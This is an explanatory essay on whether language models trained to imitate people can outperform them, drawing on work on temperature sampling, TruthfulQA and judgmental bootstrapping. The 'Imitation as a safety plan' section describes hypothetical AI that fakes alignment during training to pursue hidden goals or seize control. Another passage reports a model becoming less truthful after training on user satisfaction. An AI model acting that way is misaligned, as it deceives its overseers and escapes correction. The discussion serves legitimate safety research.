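# Where AI trained to imitate people would surpass them first, and what that means for human oversight

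## Imitation training and what it means to surpass people

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to the possible continuations of a text. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google first train these programs to predict text that people have written, including web pages, scientific papers and computer code. The finished systems answer questions, write software and make forecasts. Evaluators often compare their test results with a human baseline, which is the measured performance of a stated group of people on the same test. In *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, Cunningham (2023) asked whether a system that learns to imitate people can ever beat them.

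A model trained to imitate people might still surpass them, because human output is full of mistakes and some of these can be removed. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) points out that such a model's only objective is to match the distribution of human output, so one might expect it to equal a human expert at best. Some kinds of mistake are easier to remove than others, so models may surpass people earliest in weak human domains, the tasks people do poorly compared with their ability elsewhere. The usual candidates are judging consistently, forecasting and spotting lies. Whether this is so matters for oversight, the work of checking, grading and correcting what an AI system does, because people do much of that work and it draws on some of the same weak abilities.

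### How imitation training works

Software first cuts text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. *Foundations of machine learning*, a set of Oxford lecture slides (Kasy 2027), uses as its running example Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI with a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens. Training then repeats one step an enormous number of times. The model receives the beginning of a real document and gives every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. The training program computes a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token the writer actually used. It then adjusts the model's internal numbers to give that token a slightly higher probability.

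Suppose that nine in ten people who wrote "The capital of Switzerland is" continued with "Bern", and one in ten with "Zurich". A model that gives Bern 90% and Zurich 10% incurs an average penalty of 0.33, using natural logarithms. A model that gives Bern 99% and Zurich 1% is closer to the truth about Switzerland, but its penalty is 0.47. No split has a lower penalty than 90/10. Kasy shows that, in general, the true distribution of the text minimises the expected penalty. Imitation training in this sense therefore rewards a model for matching what people write, including their errors at the rate they make them, and gives no reward for being right.

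People tend to write about what they know, so a model that predicts the likely answer to a question about insects is mostly predicting entomologists, not the general population. Cunningham thinks this explains much of why language models work so well, but notes awkward cases such as astrology, where the model draws on astrologers. Any claim that a model beats "people" therefore has to specify whether it means the people who wrote the relevant text or some other group.

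To produce text, the software draws a token at random according to the model's probabilities, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text until it draws an end marker. A setting called temperature, T, adjusts the probabilities before each draw. The software raises each one to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to one. At T = 1 nothing changes, and the Swiss model outputs "Zurich" one time in ten. Lowering T to 0.5 raises the probability of "Bern" to about 99%, and raising T to 2 reduces it to 75%. As T approaches zero, the probability of drawing the most probable token approaches 100%. Drawing tokens with T close to zero is called low-temperature sampling.

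Much of the later argument depends on the temperature, T, at which a model's answers are sampled. Zhang and colleagues proved that a perfect imitator sampled at T = 1 never scores higher than the best of the experts who produced its data. The proof assumes unlimited data and that every expert is equally likely to answer every question. Each of the imitator's answers is then equivalent to one from a randomly chosen expert, so its expected score is the average of theirs. The guarantee no longer holds at lower temperatures, because the model then gives the answer that the experts collectively favour most, which amounts to a majority vote.

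### Reinforcement learning comes afterwards

A model that has had only this training on text is a base model. Developers usually then train it on demonstrations, which are prompts paired with good responses from people or stronger models. Cunningham counts this as imitation too, but of a smaller group. If the developer pays non-experts to write the responses, the model shifts towards predicting what they would write, and may lose some of the specialist knowledge it picked up earlier.

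In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own attempts at a task, a grader scores them, and the training program raises the probability of the tokens in the attempts that scored well. *Stop Thinking of LLMs as Next-Token Predictors* (McGoldrick, 2026) contrasts this with the first stage of training, in which a token becomes more likely because it appeared in existing text. The grader may be an automatic check, such as whether a program runs correctly or a sum is right. It may also rely on human ratings, which move the model towards what people approve of, and that can differ from what they would have written themselves.

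Today's leading models have had both kinds of training. Olmo 3's developers first trained it to predict the next token in 5.9 trillion tokens of general text and another 150 billion of more selected material, then used demonstrations, preference pairs and tasks with checkable answers. Kasy says that most current models have similar pipelines. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports more than 10 trillion text tokens, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) states that the company's reasoning models learn to reason through reinforcement learning. Anthropic describes pretraining followed by "rigorous post-training" for Claude Fable 5.1, and its safety review of that model covers the reinforcement learning environments. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* also lists both stages.

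A high score from one of these systems is therefore weak evidence about imitation, since the reward stage may have produced it. The first stage no longer uses only human data either. OpenAI included text generated by GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 in Astra's training data, and Anthropic also used synthetic data from other models. Overshoot is when a model trained on people's output does a task better than those people. The clearest tests of it come from base models and from small models that researchers train only on human data.

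### Four meanings of "superhuman"

Cunningham distinguishes four meanings of "better than people," and in practice a model can be better in one sense but not in another. In the table below, which simplifies his notation, *a* is the correct answer to a question, *c* is the model's answer, h₁ to hₘ are the answers of *m* people, and H is the average of those answers. E stands for the average over all the questions. Squaring the errors keeps misses in opposite directions from canceling and gives large misses more weight.

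| Sense | The model's error is no larger than | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | the error of a typical person | E[(c − a)²] ≤ average over i of E[(hᵢ − a)²] |
| Medium | the error of the averaged answer | E[(c − a)²] ≤ E[(H − a)²] |
| Strong | the error of the best person | E[(c − a)²] ≤ minᵢ E[(hᵢ − a)²] |
| Super-strong | the error of whoever is best on each question | E[(c − a)²] ≤ E[minᵢ (hᵢ − a)²] |

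Neither the medium nor the strong sense is always harder to meet, because a crowd's average sometimes beats its best member, but sometimes one member is so good that averaging in the others only makes the result worse. The super-strong sense compares the model with an imaginary team that always knows which of its members to believe.

Cunningham argues that imitation can easily reach the first three senses by cancelling noise and pooling specialists, but that the fourth needs something further. The claim about the fourth seems right for questions with a fixed list of answers, because a majority vote cannot produce a correct answer that nobody gave. It is too strict for numerical estimates. If two people guess 90 and 110 and the truth is 100, their average is more accurate than either guess.

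Evaluators already use several of these standards, sometimes within one document. When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5 in July 2026, the model scored 0.59 on a virology test where human experts averaged 0.221. "Better than experts" is a fair description of that result, but only in something like the weak sense. For a task in modelling and designing RNA sequences, which 57 skilled participants had also attempted, Anthropic set one threshold at the participants' 75th percentile and another at the top participant's score. Opus 5's average passed the 75th-percentile threshold on both parts of the task.

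### Noise and shared bias

Whether a model that imitates people can pass them depends on what their errors are made of. Noise is error that varies from person to person or from day to day, and it cancels when someone averages many answers. Shared bias is error that most people make in the same direction, and averaging leaves it where it was. The two add up exactly. For any set of answers to one question,

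average of (hᵢ − a)² = (H − a)² + average of (hᵢ − H)²

The left side is the individuals' average squared error. On the right, the first term is the squared error of their averaged answer, which is the shared bias, and the second is the spread of the answers around that average. The spread cannot be negative, so the squared error of the averaged answer is never larger than the individuals' average squared error.

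Suppose people estimate a quantity whose true value is 100 in each of two domains. In domain A their answers average 110, with a standard deviation of 20. In domain B they average 120, with a standard deviation of 10. The mean squared error is 10² + 20² = 500 in A and 20² + 10² = 500 in B, so anyone who graded individuals would conclude that people are equally bad at both.

A model that reproduces the full range of human answers, sampling at T = 1, also scores 500 in both. A model that gives the average answer scores 100 in A and 400 in B. In more familiar units, its typical miss falls from about 22 to 10 in A, and from about 22 to only 20 in B. How badly people do at a task is thus a poor guide to how much an imitator can gain on them. (Low-temperature sampling gives the most common answer, which matches the average only when answers bunch evenly around their centre. With lopsided answers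 the two differ, and the most common one may be better or worse.)

The example also shows why the four senses matter, because whom the model surpasses depends on why people's answers vary, even when its scores are the same. If the spread reflects lasting differences between people and follows a bell curve, about a third of the people in A and half of those in B are still more accurate than the averaged answer. The model then beats the typical person but loses to many individuals. If the spread instead comes from each person's answers varying between occasions, everyone has the same long-run error of 500, and the averaged answer beats even the best person in both domains.

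### Three views of what imitation can produce

The reinforcement learning researchers Silver and Sutton (2025) argue that imitation can bring a system to about the level of a competent human, but not much further. To become superhuman, they argue, a system has to learn from the results of its own actions. Their claim is about broad superhuman intelligence more than any single task, but on the simplest reading, the model in the example would score 500 in both domains.

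On the averaging view, imitation removes the part of human error that differs between people and keeps the rest, so the predicted error is 100 in A and 400 in B. Models should then surpass people early in domains where people do poorly because of noise, and should gain little where most people make the same mistake.

The remaining view is that predicting people well takes more than human ability, because a good predictor has to capture what lies behind the text as well as the habits of its writers. *How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?*, from the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, states that training on predicting humans is enough to surpass them "in principle". Cunningham suggests that a model might do so by, for example, combining facts that no single person holds or drawing on knowledge that people use but can't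 state. If this view is correct, shared bias sets no floor, and a model that learned only from the people in domain B could score well below 400.

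## The view that imitation stops at the human level

A model that copies people exactly, sampled at temperature 1, makes each mistake as often as they do. Zhang and colleagues proved that such a model can't outperform the best person it copies. Their proof is the strongest support for Silver and Sutton's view that imitation stops at about the human level.

The limit applies to the model's average score, not to every answer. If one writer in a hundred has a brilliant solution to some problem, a model that imitates those writers exactly will produce it in about one sample in a hundred. Someone who draws a thousand samples will probably get several brilliant ones, but will still need a way to recognise them, which imitation does not provide. A model can also know more than any single person without exceeding the limit in any subject, for example by equalling entomologists on insects and lawyers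 on contracts.

The effect of sampling is easiest to see in a long task. Suppose a job has 20 steps, and at each one people independently make the right choice 95% of the time and the same wrong choice otherwise. They finish without a mistake about 36% of the time, and so does a model that copies them exactly, sampled at temperature T = 1. At T = 0.5 the model makes the right choice 99.7% of the time and finishes without a mistake about 95% of the time, although it has learned nothing new. Imitation therefore stops at the human level only if developers leave the model's probabilities unchanged, which they have no particular reason to do.

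### Copying shared errors

Lowering the temperature helps only where the most common answer is right. If 70% of people share a misconception, a model that imitates them exactly repeats it 70% of the time at a temperature of 1, 84% of the time at 0.5, and almost always as the temperature approaches zero. Lowering the temperature would amplify cognitive biases, which are systematic errors of judgement, in the same way wherever most of the people who wrote the relevant text showed the bias.

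In *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) tested language models on common misconceptions. They wrote 817 questions that some people would answer falsely, in 38 categories including health, law and conspiracy theories. They tested a first batch on OpenAI's GPT-3 and dropped the questions it consistently got right, which left 437. They then wrote 380 more without testing them. Any answer that asserted nothing false counted as truthful, including "No comment".

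The best model, the largest GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthfulness, answered truthfully 58% of the time, against a human baseline of 94%. For answers that were both truthful and informative, the figures were 21% and 87%. The baseline came from one person, who answered 250 of the questions with internet access and a suggested two minutes for each. It therefore represents a fairly careful person with a search engine, not the public whose misconceptions the models had picked up.

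Larger models generally did worse. Asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 gave a true but unhelpful answer, and the largest predicted seven years of bad luck. In another family of models, the largest was 17% less truthful than one 60 times smaller. Lin and colleagues explain that larger models are better at learning what people write, including the false parts. To test this, they changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia or common sense. Larger models did better on those questions, so the question format was probably not the problem.

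Lin and colleagues took their main results at temperature zero, so picking the most probable answer did not remove the errors. This fits the averaging view as well as it fits the view that imitation stops at the human level, because averaging is not supposed to remove shared bias. The result is also little evidence of what the models knew, since imitation training does not reward being right. The 58% figure probably understates how well the models would do on misconceptions in general, because GPT-3 had already failed at least some of the time on more than half of the questions.

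The trend with size later reversed. *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* (Evans, Chua and Lin, 2025) reported that the highest scorers were now often the most capable models, such as Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Such models have had further training, and the questions and answers, public since 2021, may have been in their training data, so it would be a mistake to credit imitation with the reversal.

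The multiple-choice scores are also hard to interpret. Evans and colleagues released a new version because a flaw in the old ones could have inflated scores, but the new one has weaknesses too. In *judging by the cover*, a web page hosted by the University of Utah, a simple statistical model tells true answers from false ones 68.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, using only six surface features of the answers, such as length and number of negations.

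Models still in imitation training give cleaner evidence. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) first showed such models some obviously true or false claims, such as that the Renaissance began in Japan. It then tested them on common misconceptions and on surprising truths, such as that a day on Mercury lasts longer than a year there. A model that judges claims by how plausible they sound will do badly on this test. As training continued, the models switched back and forth between tracking truth and tracking plausibility instead of steadily improving. More imitation training evidently doesn't reliably correct the errors people share, though it doesn't seem to prevent models from getting past them either.

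Whether training on something other than imitation helps more, as Lin and colleagues hoped, depends on what the training rewards. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) measured how closely a model's claims followed the facts it was given, on a scale from 0 to 1. The score fell from 0.575 to 0.269 after the model was trained on user satisfaction. Judging by its answers to multiple-choice questions, the model could still identify the facts almost as well as before, but it had become less likely to report them.

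### Copying style without ability

An imitator may also only appear to reach the human level. The best-known evidence comes from models that imitated another model. In 2023, several groups trained small, openly available models on the outputs of OpenAI's ChatGPT, and some reported results close to ChatGPT's. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary Language Models* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) tested these claims.

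They trained base models with between 1.5 and 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network, on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's output, collected mainly from conversations that users had posted online. About 70 crowd workers then compared the imitation models' answers to 255 new prompts with ChatGPT's, without knowing which were ChatGPT's. The workers rated around 70% of the best imitation model's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better.

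On automatic tests of general knowledge, factual recall, programming and school mathematics, however, the imitation models closed little or none of the gap between their base models and ChatGPT, and on some tests more imitation data made them worse. When the researchers asked how one reinforcement learning method improves on another, ChatGPT gave a mostly correct answer, and an imitation model gave a completely wrong one in the same format of an introduction, a numbered list and a summary. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that the raters had responded to the confident, well-organised style, and that people without expertise or a lot of time could miss the factual errors. They also used GPT-4 as a judge, and its ratings showed the same trends as the crowd workers'.

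Two other results suggest why the copies fell short. Starting from a larger base model helped far more than adding imitation data. When the researchers trained a model only on ChatGPT's answers to one kind of factual question, its accuracy on those questions rose sharply. So imitation transferred ability where the examples covered the task thoroughly. Elsewhere, the small models seem to have learned what all the examples shared, which was mostly style.

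This study is weaker support for a ceiling at the human level than it may seem. The copies were inexact and ended up well below their source, whereas the supposed ceiling would apply to a copy that has already caught up. They were also trained on a few months of another system's conversations, while a model that imitates people may have read trillions of tokens from millions of writers. The finding that applies best to such a model is that raters saw near-parity where there was a large gap.

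### Copying what people know but not how they learn

People improve at things over months and years. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* that imitation can capture what a person knows at one moment but not how the person learns more.

Byrnes's main example is a deep Q network, a program that learns to play Atari games by trial and error, changing its own weights (parameters) as it goes. Suppose a transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models, trains on a record of the program's moves over a million rounds, as the program improves from random play. The developer then freezes the transformer's weights and has it predict one move after another. To keep improving as the program would, the transformer would have to reproduce the effect of millions of weight changes without changing its own weights. He thinks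 this is impossible in practice.

Byrnes grants that an ideal imitator could reproduce how a person learns. With unlimited computing power, it could search every possible program, find the person's learning algorithm and run it. A real imitator is limited to the transformer that comes closest. Byrnes expects a language model to be good at imitating an ordinary person, Joe, as he is today or as he would be after a month of studying a new branch of mathematics. He doesn't expect it to imitate the month of study, at least not in a way that would extend to Joe spending years building a field that nobody has written about yet.

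One reader objected in the comments that a model can write notes to itself and read them later, so it doesn't have to do all its learning in a single pass through the network. Byrnes replied with a thought experiment in which a model is trained on text with every trace of linear algebra removed, then given linear algebra textbooks to read without any change to its weights. He predicted that the model could not build on the subject, because each concept rests on others it hasn't learned, and that it would be as unprepared for its own notes as for the textbooks. The reader thought that reinforcement learning might teach a model to write explanations that suited it better. Nobody had run the experiment, so both views rest on intuition.

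Byrnes's argument applies to imitation, not to AI in general. He expects that someone will eventually invent a system that keeps learning in the full sense by some other method. Others think this may be fairly easy. *Teaching AI to learn*, an article in the AI news outlet Transformer, quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as having "some evidence" that the problem is less difficult than it seems. His colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026.

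The argument matters less in domains where people perform poorly. Grading an essay consistently or judging whether a witness is lying takes minutes or hours and draws mostly on what the person already knows. A frozen copy could surpass people at such tasks even if it could not learn a new profession.

### Imitation as a safety plan

If imitation did stop at the human level, it might offer a way to build AI that people could check. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano describes the simplest version, which he calls a "copycat", in a blog essay that also appears on Arbital as *Against mimicry*. The copycat predicts what its user would do in a situation and does that. Its appeal is that it "never does anything you wouldn't do". For example, it would not plot to take over the world unless its user would. It could still be very useful, since a developer could run many copies at once, at faster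 than human speed.

In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) argue against the claim that imitation learning could lead to human extinction. They point out that no person has ever gained total control over humanity, and argue that very few people who did would then accept extinction. A system that did both would be an extremely poor imitation of a person, and training pushes an imitator towards being indistinguishable from one. They contrast this with reinforcement learning over long periods, which aims to make a system as competent as possible rather than as human-like as possible. They want regulators to restrict this kind of reinforcement learning without placing the same burden on imitators.

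Most of the paper considers how something dangerous might form inside an imitator. One worry, from the AI researcher David Krueger, is that a learner that favours simple explanations might settle on the rule "achieve X in the best possible way" because it is simpler than "achieve X as a person would". The best possible way might involve seizing control of everything that could interfere. Cohen and Hutter reply that even the most painstaking human work looks nothing like such a seizure of control, so a capable imitator would easily tell the two rules apart.

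They also consider a scenario adapted from work by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, in which part of the model has its own goals. This part goes along with imitation during training to avoid being altered, then pursues its goals later. Cohen and Hutter point out that some other part of the model must be doing the imitating. During training the scheming part only approves the result, and a component that always output "yes" would do that equally well. They expect training to gradually remove the scheming part, though they admit that the argument is not conclusive and that some network designs complicate it.

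In a comment on Vasco Grilo's 2024 forum post of *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Matthew Barnett agreed with the paper's conclusion but not with its reasoning. Barnett argued that nobody has taken over the world because nobody has been able to, so we can't learn from history what people would do with that much power. Barnett thinks imitators are likely to be safe because they will not be very powerful, but doesn't consider weakness a sound basis for safety in the long run. Grilo answered that most people lose interest in gaining more wealth and power beyond some point, and that a good imitator would too.

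If imitators can surpass people, it matters a good deal whether Barnett or Cohen and Hutter are right. Barnett's reason for expecting safety depends on imitators stopping at the human level, so it would no longer hold. Cohen and Hutter's reason could still hold, but only if the imitator's aims stayed human as it became more capable.

Their defence also doesn't cover today's leading models, because developers train these with reinforcement learning as well as imitation. During that stage, developers commonly penalise a model for drifting too far from the purely predictive model it started as, which looks like a way to keep the safety of imitation. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) found in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that such a penalty does not reliably prevent bad behaviour.

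Christiano himself calls the copycat "ultimately seriously flawed", because the strengths and weaknesses of machines differ from those of people. He imagines a person showing a robot how to stack blocks. The person succeeds 95% of the time, in about three seconds, and otherwise knocks the pile over. The robot can fail just as the person does, but it needs ten seconds to stack the blocks.

A robot that knocks the blocks over every time is the best copy of the person by several natural measures, because the person knocks them over in 5% of trials but never stacks them slowly. One standard measure of mismatch, the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the robot's behaviour from the person's, is about 3.0 for a robot that always fails (the natural logarithm of 1/0.05) and infinite for a robot that ever stacks the blocks slowly. Yet the user wants the robot to stack them slowly. In Arbital's copy of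 the essay, Christiano concludes that there is no guarantee that a copycat "won't do anything I wouldn't do", and that nobody should want such a guarantee.

His suggested remedies weaken the human-level limit further. One is to have the system maximise a rater's score for how well it reproduces the intended behaviour, instead of copying that behaviour directly. This brings back some of the risks of maximisation that imitation was meant to avoid. Another, for tasks that people do badly, is to train the system to imitate a person working with an AI assistant. The target would then be the pair's performance, which may be well above that of a person alone.

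The robot in this example falls short of the person, but inexact imitation can also make a system better than the person it imitates. A model might be unable to reproduce the effects of a tired judge's mood, because nothing in the text reveals the mood, and so could be more consistent than the judge. The same system could be worse than people at one task and better at another, and a person checking its work would need to know which is which. Even an exact copy would sometimes be hard to check, because it would deceive people as often and as skilfully as the writers it learned from, and people may be especially bad at spotting lies.

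## The averaging view: models of human judges that beat the judges

Psychologists found in the 1960s that a formula fitted only to a person's own judgments could predict actual outcomes better than the person did. This is the oldest evidence for the averaging view, the idea that imitation removes the noise in human judgment and keeps the rest. Such a formula is a much simpler imitator than a language model, so researchers can calculate where the improvement comes from.

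The work grew out of a dispute about a different kind of formula. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared clinicians with statistical formulas at predictions such as how patients would respond to treatment. The clinicians and formulas had the same information about each case. Psychologists had expected the formula to set a minimum standard that an experienced clinician would exceed, but it won or tied in every study. As the psychologist Dawes (1972) put it in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*, "the floor was a ceiling". *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016) reports that in a later review of 136 studies, formulas were again typically at least as accurate as people, though people won some of the comparisons.

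*Predicting Juror Predisposition Using Machine Learning* (2026) reports that two machine-learning models predicted which way jurors were leaning better than a majority vote of professional jury consultants who had the same questionnaires. A majority vote already cancels some of the individual consultants' random errors, so the models probably also gained by weighing the answers better.

Researchers fitted all of these formulas to outcomes, so the fitting rewarded accuracy. But a formula fitted to a person's judgments is a simple case of imitation training, because the fitting rewards matching those judgments, whether or not they are accurate.

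### Twenty-nine psychologists and their copies

*Man Versus Model of Man* (Goldberg, 1970) describes a psychologist at a suicide prevention centre who has to judge from phone calls how likely each caller is to attempt suicide, but only occasionally learns what happened afterwards. Without records of outcomes, nobody can fit a formula of Meehl's kind. Goldberg thought that a formula fitted to the psychologist's own ratings could still help. A psychologist who is bored, tired or ill may rate the same case differently on different days, and the formula would keep the psychologist's general strategy while removing these fluctuations.

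Goldberg tested the idea on a task with known outcomes. Meehl had collected personality test results for 861 psychiatric patients whom hospitals and clinics had diagnosed as either psychotic or neurotic. Each patient's profile consisted of 11 scores, and 29 clinical psychologists had rated every profile on an 11-step scale from least to most psychotic. For each psychologist, Goldberg used linear regression to find the weighted sum of the 11 scores that best matched that psychologist's ratings. He did not use the diagnoses at this stage. The weighted sum is a model of the judge, and it always gives the same rating to the same profile.

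Goldberg then compared the psychologists and their models by how well their ratings correlated with the diagnoses, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The lens model equation, which psychologists had worked out a few years earlier, splits a judge's accuracy into parts:

rₐ = G·Rₑ·Rₛ + C·√(1 − Rₑ²)·√(1 − Rₛ²)

The table defines the terms and gives Goldberg's results for the typical psychologist and for a panel, whose rating of each patient is the average of all 29 psychologists' ratings. Cues are the information a judge works from, here the test scores.

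| Term | Meaning | Typical psychologist | Panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| rₐ | Accuracy: how well the judge's ratings correlate with the outcome | 0.28 | 0.35 |
| G | Matching: how well the model of the judge correlates with the best weighted sum of the cues for predicting the outcome | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| Rₑ | Predictability: how well that best weighted sum correlates with the outcome | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Rₛ | Consistency: how well the model of the judge correlates with the judge's actual ratings | 0.77 | 0.89 |
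| C | Other insight: how well the part of the ratings that the model of the judge misses correlates with the part of the outcome that the best weighted sum misses | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| rₘ | Accuracy of the model of the judge | 0.31 | 0.33 |

The first part of the equation is the accuracy a judge gets from weighing the cues. The second part is the accuracy that comes from anything else the judge notices, such as two scores that mean more together than separately.

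Now suppose that a judge applied the same weights to every case without fail. Rₛ would be 1, the second half of the equation would vanish, and accuracy would be G·Rₑ. This is the accuracy of the model of the judge, rₘ. Subtracting the judge's own accuracy gives the difference between them:

rₘ − rₐ = G·Rₑ·(1 − Rₛ) − C·√(1 − Rₑ²)·√(1 − Rₛ²)

The model therefore beats the judge when the gain from perfect consistency is larger than the loss of valid insight that a weighted sum can't express. For the typical psychologist, the gain was 0.68 × 0.46 × 0.23, or about 0.072. The loss was 0.08 × 0.89 × 0.64, or about 0.046, so the model was ahead by roughly 0.03.

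The improvement was small but consistent, with 25 of the 29 models beating the psychologist they copied. When Goldberg fitted each model to only a seventh of the profiles and tested it on the rest, 79% of the models were still more accurate than their psychologists. Meehl had chosen this task because clinicians believed the diagnosis depended on complicated patterns across the scores, which should have put a weighted sum at a disadvantage.

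A model of the panel, by contrast, was slightly less accurate than the panel itself. Averaging 29 ratings had already removed most of the noise, so perfect consistency could add only about 0.036 to accuracy. Averaging had also raised C from 0.08 to 0.13, presumably because the psychologists' random departures from their own formulas cancelled and the insights they shared remained. Replacing the panel with a weighted sum discarded those insights, which lowered accuracy by about 0.052.

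The panel was also more accurate than the typical model, at 0.35 against 0.31, because a model of one person removes only part of the noise. It removes the variation from one occasion to the next but keeps personal habits, such as relying too heavily on one score. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) makes the same distinction and points out that averaging out such habits requires other people's judgments. A language model learns from many writers, so in this respect it is more like a model of the panel, which still beat the typical psychologist.

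Neither the typical model nor the model of the panel was as good as the best psychologist, who scored 0.39. The typical model surpassed people only in Cunningham's weak sense. The best of the 29 models reached 0.43, but Goldberg found no reliable way to identify it without knowing the diagnoses.

The improvement also depended on the regression outputting only the judge's average response to a profile, which leaves out the noise. A language model sampled at a temperature of 1 also reproduces the variation around that average. If Goldberg had added random variation to the typical model until it was as inconsistent as the psychologist, its accuracy would have fallen to G·Rₑ·Rₛ, or about 0.24. That is below the psychologist's 0.28, because the model would have had the psychologist's noise without the psychologist's extra insight.

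### Errors the copies kept

The best weighted sum of the 11 scores, fitted to the diagnoses themselves, reached 0.46, while the model of the panel reached only 0.33. Both apply their weights with perfect consistency, so the whole gap comes from the weights. As a group, the 29 psychologists had relied too much on some scores and too little on others, and averaging their judgments did not correct this. Goldberg quotes the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Goldine Gleser, who warned in 1965 that a simulation of judges with common misconceptions would reproduce their faulty strategy.

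Armstrong (2001), in *Judgmental Bootstrapping*, describes a much older example, a 1917 study in which experts rated 500 ears of corn to predict the size of the crop. The experts largely agreed with one another, and a later model of a typical expert matched their ratings closely. But the model's predictions correlated only weakly with the actual yield, because the experts had put too much weight on ear length.

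Dawes gives a starker case in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979). Doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded a set of features for each, and then rated the overall severity of the disease. Their overall ratings had almost no correlation with how long the patients lived. Modelling the doctors did not help either, and Kaufmann and Wittmann put the change in accuracy at −0.01. But a formula fitted to the survival times did predict survival from the features the doctors had recorded. The doctors could identify relevant features but could not combine them into a useful prediction, so a model that imitated their overall ratings had no valid strategy to recover, and making use of the features required training on outcomes.

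### Which tasks favour the copy

*Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) combined 78 papers from about five decades, covering 259 task environments and almost 320,000 individual judgments. Average accuracy was 0.55 for the judges and 0.64 for the models of them. The judges' average consistency was 0.80, and C averaged only 0.05, so a model usually gained more accuracy by removing a judge's noise than it lost by leaving out the judge's insight.

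Models had a larger advantage when the outcome was more predictable and the judges were less consistent, as the equation implies. If G and Rₛ are both 0.8, for example, perfect consistency adds 0.14 to accuracy when Rₑ is 0.9 but only 0.05 when Rₑ is 0.3. People may do badly at a task because the available information barely predicts the outcome, and then an imitator can be only slightly more accurate than they are, even if their judgments are very noisy.

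The advantage was also larger when judges were given the cues instead of having to work them out, when the cues overlapped less, and when the judges had less expertise and no opportunity to learn. Karelaia and Hogarth suggest that experience may help people notice things a weighted sum leaves out. C averaged 0.17 in tasks with expert judges and 0.03 in those with novices.

These averages probably make the models look better than they are. About four-fifths of the tasks took place in laboratories, where experimenters often generated outcomes with no nonlinear patterns, so a linear model lost no accuracy by ignoring such patterns. Karelaia and Hogarth also calculated the models' accuracy from the lens model equation instead of testing the models on new cases.

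Kaufmann and Wittmann concentrated on realistic tasks and excluded studies in which judges received feedback. Models were more accurate in 42 of the remaining 52 tasks, by an average of 0.07. The average gain was 0.12 over novices but only 0.03 over experts, about the same as in Goldberg's study. The estimates were too uncertain for Kaufmann and Wittmann to conclude that expertise made a difference. Still, these results give little reason to expect a copy to greatly outperform skilled professionals.

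Armstrong reviewed 11 direct comparisons, in which the models were more accurate than the judges in eight, equally accurate in two and less accurate in one. The exception was a study of 116 interviewers who assessed 26,197 conscripts to the Israeli military. The interviewers' overall ratings had a correlation of 0.230 with the conscripts' later disciplinary records, compared with 0.216 for the models. Armstrong blames a faulty rule that the models applied more consistently than the interviewers did. The interviewers had favoured independent-minded conscripts, although independence has no obvious connection with good discipline. This can't be the full explanation, because the lens model equation implies that a model with any positive accuracy can do worse than its judge only if the judge has some valid insight that isn't in the model. The interviewers had probably noticed something that the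 models left out.

In another study, the models seemed to fall short of the judges because of how the researcher had prepared the data. Robert Libby asked 43 bank loan officers to predict which of 60 firms would go bankrupt, using five financial ratios. The officers were right about 74% of the time, and the models that imitated them about 72%. Goldberg noticed that many of the ratios had very lopsided distributions. Once he rescaled them, 72% of the models beat the officers they copied. A single ratio, assets to liabilities, was right 80% of the time, more often than either the officers or the models.

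### Random weights do about as well

In 1971 Dawes, much like Goldberg, argued that models of judges work because experts follow valid principles unreliably and a model extracts those principles. A year later he wrote, "I was wrong," because he had wondered whether the expert's weights mattered or whether almost any linear formula would have beaten the expert.

Dawes had a research assistant build formulas by scaling each cue so that a higher value predicted a higher outcome, then giving it a random positive weight. Dawes repeated this 10,000 times for each task and averaged the formulas' accuracy. He also tried giving every cue the same weight.

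| What the judges predicted | Judge | Model of judge | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis (Goldberg's data) | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Graduate students' grades, judged by students at Illinois | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| The same grades, judged by students at Oregon | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Faculty ratings of graduate students, judged by an admissions committee | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
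| Values that experimenters had assigned to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

Random weights matched or beat the judges in all five tasks. They did better than the models of the judges in three tasks and worse in two, while equal weights beat both the random weights and the models in all five. Averaging all the random formulas gives the equally weighted formula, which does better than the random formulas do on average because of the same averaging effect that helped Goldberg's panel.

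This is because a formula's predictions change little when its weights do. Suppose two unrelated cues, X and Y, are on the same scale. If one formula counts Y twice as heavily as X and another does the reverse, their predictions still have a correlation of 0.80. If the cues have a correlation of 0.5 with each other, this rises to 0.93. In practice, any sensible weights therefore predict almost as well as the best ones. In 1972 Dawes was still reluctant to give up the idea that a model distils the expert's skill. By 1979 he had concluded that, at least in these studies, the success of such models only confirmed that linear formulas in general beat human judgment.

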